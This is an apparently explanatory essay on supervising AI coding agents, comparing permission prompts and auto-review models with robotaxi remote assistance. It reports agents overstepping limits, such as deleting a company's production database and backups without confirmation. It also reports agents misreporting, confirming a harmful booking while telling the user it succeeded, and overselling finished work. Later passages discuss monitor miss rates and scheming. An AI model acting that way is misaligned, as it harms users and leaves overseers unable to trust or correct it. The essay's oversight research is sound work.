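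Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own files. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

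People were more vigilant in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The 34 who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of those that went beyond their instructions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers using an ordinary prompt rejected 45% of unsafe requests. However, 39% of the requests in the first experiment and half of those in the second should have been rejected. Dangerous requests are much rarer in real work, so Anthropic's test is probably the most realistic in this respect.

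Developers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review agents' actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A developer who reads every line of code may therefore still miss a command that deletes files, because the command's effect never appears in the code.

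Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more approval prompts.

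### Letting another model answer

Companies have responded by removing most of the prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews each risky action and allows or blocks it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 would otherwise have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 and rejected seven. After those rejections, the agent found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

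This resembles remote assistance more closely than the old prompts did, because a person hears only about the few cases that software couldn't settle. The person also has time to review them. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers took about 33 seconds per decision when the prompt organised the evidence for them. At that pace, 720 requests would take 6.6 hours, while three would take under two minutes.

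The reviewing model makes mistakes too. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The programmer Simon Willison thinks it is better than constant confirmation, but points out that the other 11% would have gone through. The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is a small gain for the attention it requires, though a person who saw three requests a day instead of dozens an hour might do much better.

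An earlier test shows that mistakes about what a user has authorised are hard to remove. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do more than its user had authorised. The reviewing model missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that staff examined, the model had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

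### Five premises

People could oversee general agents the way they oversee robotaxis. The machine does the work and requests help from a person when it is unsure, so a few people can guide many machines. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) examines, with experienced developers, how Thomas Sheridan's framework for how people supervise automated systems applies to coding agents.

The argument from robotaxis depends on five premises, and a dangerous moment ends well only if all of them hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

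| Premise | Robotaxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent notices its doubt | Not always: vehicles have entered closed lanes with no recorded request | Not always: agents ask more on harder tasks, but some note a hazard and proceed |
| It can pause safely | Depends on where it stops | Usually, if it pauses before a step that nobody can undo |
| The person can judge from what is shown, in the time available | Often, but an assistant was wrong about the Austin school bus | Often not, if the prompt shows only a command |
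| Requests do not all arrive at once | Fails in a citywide event such as San Francisco's blackout | Usually holds for one person with a few agents, but a shared fault can stop them all |
| The agent reports honestly | The assistant can compare the software's picture with live video | The user may have only the agent's account |

Agents can recognize their own uncertainty to some extent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic also describes honest mistakes in which an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy. An agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and methods such as conformal prediction help only if the new case resembles those used for calibration.

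An agent can also recognise a hazard and go ahead anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate websites on tasks in which a fact about the person makes the requested action harmful. In one case, an agent wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking. For one version of the DeepSeek model at its default setting, in 81–87% of the runs that ended in harm, the agent wrote down the conflict between the request and the fact, then reported success without telling the user. These percentages exclude runs in which the agent stopped, so they don't show how often a recognised hazard leads to harm.

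Having the agent consider whether anything should stop the confirmation reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. Agents chose to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the important fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Office work constantly requires an agent to connect a hazard with something it read minutes earlier, which a driving system rarely has to do.

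The clearest advantage of software agents over vehicles is that they can usually pause safely. A stationary car may block an ambulance, whereas a coding agent that waits overnight usually only delays its work. There are exceptions, such as an agent halfway through moving records between two systems. The pause also has to come before the harmful step, because a computer can finish that step faster than anyone can react. Users' willingness to interrupt therefore offers little protection against a single destructive command.

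Whether a person can judge a request depends heavily on the display. A remote assistant may misread a street but can see it, while a person approving a software agent's command may not see what the command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The paper found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effects on their files.

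An agent can show more of its work without people having to check every step. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant would rather do the task without an agent than check each of its steps. Participants accepted fewer checks when the agent was accurate. This makes sense because an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes ten in a row without a mistake about 90% of the time, while one that gets 95% right does so only about 60% of the time and needs a check partway through.

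Simultaneous requests are a smaller problem for an individual than for a robotaxi company. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. A company with thousands of agents would be more exposed. If a password expired or a shared service failed, every agent that relied on it might ask for help within minutes, though unlike stopped robotaxis, the waiting agents wouldn't block a street. Auto mode could also cause a surge itself, because it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A faulty update to the reviewing model might push many sessions over those limits at once.

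The premise that agents report honestly may be the weakest one for software agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Baumann and colleagues cite a finding by the research organisation Transluce that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of the published sessions. Both figures can be right, because a daily user could meet the problem often even if it affected only a small share of sessions, and the survey also counted mistakes that were not overselling.

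One remedy is to rely on evidence other than the agent's own explanations. Anthropic's reviewing model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not its explanations, so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the review. A human supervisor needs a similar record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

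### Whether to delete a customer database

Suppose a small company asks an agent to reduce its storage bill. The agent finds a database called "customers_old". Nobody has added a record to it for three weeks, but a program reads it on the first of each month to prepare invoices. The agent doesn't know about the program and is unsure whether to delete the database.

A yes/no prompt shows the owner "Delete customers_old?" and perhaps a command. The owner infers from the name that nobody needs the data, and approves. A better prompt would quote the owner's original request, identify the exact database, and show how many records it holds, when they were last read and where any backup is. It would also state what the agent could not find out.

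Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts of increasing detail, with 20 people and 240 decisions per prompt. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
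| The user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Evidence clearly seems to help. Organising it may help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance (the plausible range is from 20 points better to 4 points worse). People approved seven of 30 unsafe requests in each format when the problem depended on a link across several steps. An invoice program that runs once a month could be just as easy to miss.

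A reversible preview relies less on the owner's judgement. The system blocks access to the database without erasing it, lists the programs known to use it, and keeps the data for 35 days, which is long enough to include one invoice run. If the invoices fail on the first of the month, someone restores access, and the invoices go out late with no records lost.

Suppose agents make 100 requests to delete databases that are still in use. At the experiment's rates, people would approve 55 with the short description and 24 with the best prompt. If deletions were delayed by 35 days and staff noticed 90% of the mistakes in that time, five or six databases would be permanently lost with the short description and two or three with the best prompt. The delay alone prevents more losses than the best prompt alone if staff notice at least 57% of the mistakes in time. Real reviewers would probably approve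 more bad requests than these volunteers did, which strengthens the case for the delay.

Some actions, such as sending an email, have no reversible version, and a privacy law may require a company to erase data promptly. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its general developer service appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include about 80 such actions, which a person could review in about 45 minutes at 33 seconds each. The estimate came from Claude's reading of individual actions, so it could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

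An owner could give a software agent a wrong "No" like the one in Austin. If the agent asks "Is this an active customer database?", the owner may answer "No" because the customers are old ones, although a program still uses the data. The question combines two facts, and the answer removes the agent's reason for caution. The agent should ask separately whether the records concern customers and whether anything uses them. If the owner says nothing uses them but the log shows that a program read the database two weeks ago, the system should show the owner the contradiction and leave the database alone until someone resolves it, which costs only a few dollars in storage.

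A "No" can also rule out less than the user intends. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. An owner who refuses to let an agent delete a database to save space probably doesn't want it to empty the tables instead.

The owner could set a rule in advance, but people may avoid committing to one. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, a deletion nobody had requested, 17 of the 29 who saw the prompt approved it, compared with 12 of 34 in the group without rules. Overall, the share of unrequested actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules. Setting rules may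 have made people feel protected, but the comparison wasn't fully random because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules.

None of these prompts helps if the agent doesn't ask. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Crane complained that there was no confirmation step. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

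A delay enforced by the storage provider would have protected PocketOS whether or not the agent had any doubt. It would also have protected the backups, which the same command deleted.

### How far the comparison goes

Those who see remote assistance as a proven way to scale human judgement can cite Waymo. A small remote staff supports its whole fleet, which has a much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar illustration, with three questions for a person in 10,000 actions. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this adds delay without necessarily adding safety. In its view, what matters is whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

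The evidence on approvals supports Anthropic's objection to asking users to approve every action more strongly than it supports the claim that auto mode is safe. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, another model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not a random sample. Agent companies also have no measure as good as Waymo's comparison of injuries per mile with those of human drivers, because nobody has an agreed unit of office work or a reliable count of the damage.

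The main objection to applying this pattern to general agents is that driving is a bounded task. A robotaxi has a destination, traffic laws and a map of the streets it may use, and most questions to a remote assistant concern something visible. An agent's user may have said only "sort out the invoices". Companies can confine an agent to a sandbox, which is rather like a vehicle's operational design domain, but the agent can still do the wrong thing inside it, and no sensor can measure what the user meant. Anthropic's reviewing model misjudged what the user meant when it treated a vague request as consent.

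People also seem to be less involved in more complex work. On Anthropic's developer service, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones such as writing a compiler. Remote assistance is meant to do the opposite and bring a person in for the difficult cases. An agent could do the same by asking for help at the right times, but agents rarely asked questions in the published sessions, so there is little reason to assume that it will.

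A different objection concerns agents whose aims conflict with oversight. A robotaxi's software has no evident stake in whether an assistant answers yes or no. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle, which is why OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent. They also warn that this separation does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. The robotaxi precedent does not help with scheming either, because remote assistance relies on the vehicle to decide when to ask and to describe its situation truthfully.

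Help requests are therefore a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is trying to cooperate but makes mistakes. If an agent might not cooperate, the useful safeguards in the example are those that don't depend on it asking for help. The storage provider can delay every deletion, the company can withhold passwords the task doesn't need, and staff can check a random sample of finished work against records the agent cannot edit.
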